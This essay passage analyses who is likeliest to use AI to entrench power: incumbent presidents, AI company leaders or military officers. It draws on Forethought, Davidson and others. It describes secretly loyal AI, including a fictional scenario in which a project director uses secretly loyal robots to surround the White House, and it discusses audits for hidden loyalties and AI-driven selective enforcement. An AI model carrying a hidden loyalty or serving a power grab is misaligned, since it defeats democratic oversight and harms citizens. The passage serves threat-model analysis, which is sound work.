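An alliance between a head of state and an AI developer may be the most dangerous arrangement, because it would combine the former's legal authority with the latter's technology. By default, the developer has the strongest AI first, and a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get exclusive use of it. A cooperative developer could hand it over, and the government could offer contracts, protection from competitors or control of a national AI project in return.

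Access to the strongest models already depends on decisions by private companies. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, it judged the model too dangerous for general release and at first gave access only to selected partners so that they could repair their systems. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post from that spring, calls this responsible but notes that one company was deciding who could defend themselves. It argues that coup plotters would try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever company controls the best AI. It also argues that such models reduce the number of people a plot needs, because a few attackers can disrupt important systems at a critical moment.

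A president and an AI developer who planned a takeover together would have good reason to fear each other. The developer could build AI that was secretly loyal to it, and the president could seize the company once it had delivered the AI. Forethought's scenario about a fictional government project ends with the project's director using secretly loyal robots to surround the White House. A president who knew of this danger would want several suppliers, which would weaken the alliance and make a takeover harder for everyone.

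How a count classifies alliances can decide the comparison. If it assigns each takeover to whoever acted first, as Daniel Treisman's count of breakdowns does, an alliance that a president proposed counts as the incumbent's. If alliances form their own category, the incumbent's share falls. It seems better to count them with incumbents when the president would end up as ruler, because the claim is about whose rule becomes permanent. Forethought's fictional project director held a government post but was not an incumbent, so that case would count against the claim.

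Measures against one route to entrenchment can strengthen another. Hadshar notes that government oversight of AI companies lowers the risk of a company takeover but gives officials more control that they could abuse. Audits for secret loyalties have the same effect, since they could expose a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company might have built to switch off systems a government was misusing. So if safeguards against companies work, incumbents could account for a larger share of the remaining danger.

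### Sudden or gradual

An incumbent with capable AI could choose a sudden self-coup or gradual aggrandizement. AI would help a self-coup most at the point where past attempts failed, when the leader orders people to close parliament. But that would require machines that can clear a building and a military that already uses them. Until both exist, a leader who attempts a self-coup needs nearly the same accomplices as Alberto Fujimori did.

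Even a president with a loyal robot army might avoid a sudden break with democracy. Davidson expects such a president to show no more force than necessary, because it helps if people still see the government as legitimate. The president would ignore one check on presidential power after another and use drones to send protesters home, until everyone understood that nothing could stop the president. Courts and newspapers could stay open throughout, and it would be hard to say exactly when democracy ended.

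AI could make gradual steps toward autocracy harder to notice than Orbán's were. Orbán had to pass laws, which opponents could read and foreign lawyers could compare. A government that replaces election staff or case officers with software may need only a purchase order and confidential instructions. Each purchase could have an honest purpose, such as saving money.

AI might also open the gradual route to leaders without a legislative majority, who have tended to attempt self-coups because they could not change the law. Such a president could change how agencies apply existing laws, for example by enforcing them in full against opponents. Forethought notes that governments often leave legal powers unused for lack of staff, and cheap AI would remove that limit. The legislature could cut off funding for these changes if it knew how to detect them.

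AI could also help opponents resist entrenchment. A court or a newspaper could use a model to compare thousands of enforcement decisions and find a pattern of selective enforcement in weeks. They would need access to the records, so a leader would have a strong motive to close them. The most likely sequence, which Venezuela followed without AI, is therefore gradual entrenchment, with a sudden illegal act only if an election, a court or an investigation threatened to stop it.

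Any of these leaders would still have to keep power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not necessarily permanent, and that anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why the means of correction would fail. When Qureshi pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell, Hadshar replied that other countries had conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. An AI system that replaced officials and soldiers would protect a ruler from revolt at home, but not from stronger countries. A ruler of the leading AI power would face less danger from other countries, so the United States and China matter more than a count of countries would suggest.

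### Who holds which view, and what would change it

Most writers on AI-assisted entrenchment name several routes without firmly ranking them. Forethought lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions foreign enemies, people at the companies that build automated forces, and those already in power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* treats political leaders who entrench themselves, elected or not, as a separate danger from military leaders who gain control of loyal machines.

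Davidson saw considerations on both sides when comparing presidents with company leaders. For the United States, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup by any route at about 10 percent, a figure Davidson called "very made up". When Filan asked why, Davidson suggested two uncertain steps of perhaps 40 percent each, which multiply to 16 percent, and treated that as roughly the same as 10 percent. Davidson then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since there are two routes to add together. The estimate does not show how the risk divides between them.

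These writers do not independently confirm one another. *Extreme Power Concentration* reports that the work comes largely from Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, with scattered contributions from elsewhere. The essay on secretly loyal AI thanks Davidson for discussions. Researchers who study democratic breakdown have mostly examined incumbents, and those who study AI have mostly examined companies, so each group may see the danger it knows best.

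On the evidence so far, an incumbent is the most likely single starting point for AI-assisted entrenchment in most democracies. The case is strongest in countries where no leading AI company is based, because a takeover by a company leader would have to come from abroad. In the United States an incumbent is still the most likely starting point, mainly because a president can act openly and use AI that already exists. Whether an incumbent is more likely than all rivals combined is much less certain, and the answer could change within a few years.

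AI-assisted entrenchment would look more likely to start with an incumbent if a government demanded systems that obey a named person or drop legal checks, took over the leading AI projects, or automated an electoral commission under the president's control. It would also look more likely if final court rulings let governments punish suppliers for refusing their demands, or if a legislature stopped asking what instructions government AI receives.

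The clearest evidence that entrenchment might start with company leaders would be the discovery of a deliberate, broad secret loyalty in a widely used model. This route would also become more plausible if a company pulled a year or more ahead of its rivals or let its models train their successors without human review, particularly if the armed forces bought most of their systems from that company. The case for military officers would strengthen most if armies fielded autonomous ground forces whose command software a few generals could change without civilian approval.

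Every estimate would fall if Congress created the independent evaluator that Dillingham and colleagues propose, or if governments divided important work among several suppliers. The most informative event would be an attempted self-coup in a country where AI systems already did much of the government's work. If those systems refused or stalled, as some of Yoon Suk Yeol's soldiers did, that would be strong evidence against the premise that AI removes the need for willing people.
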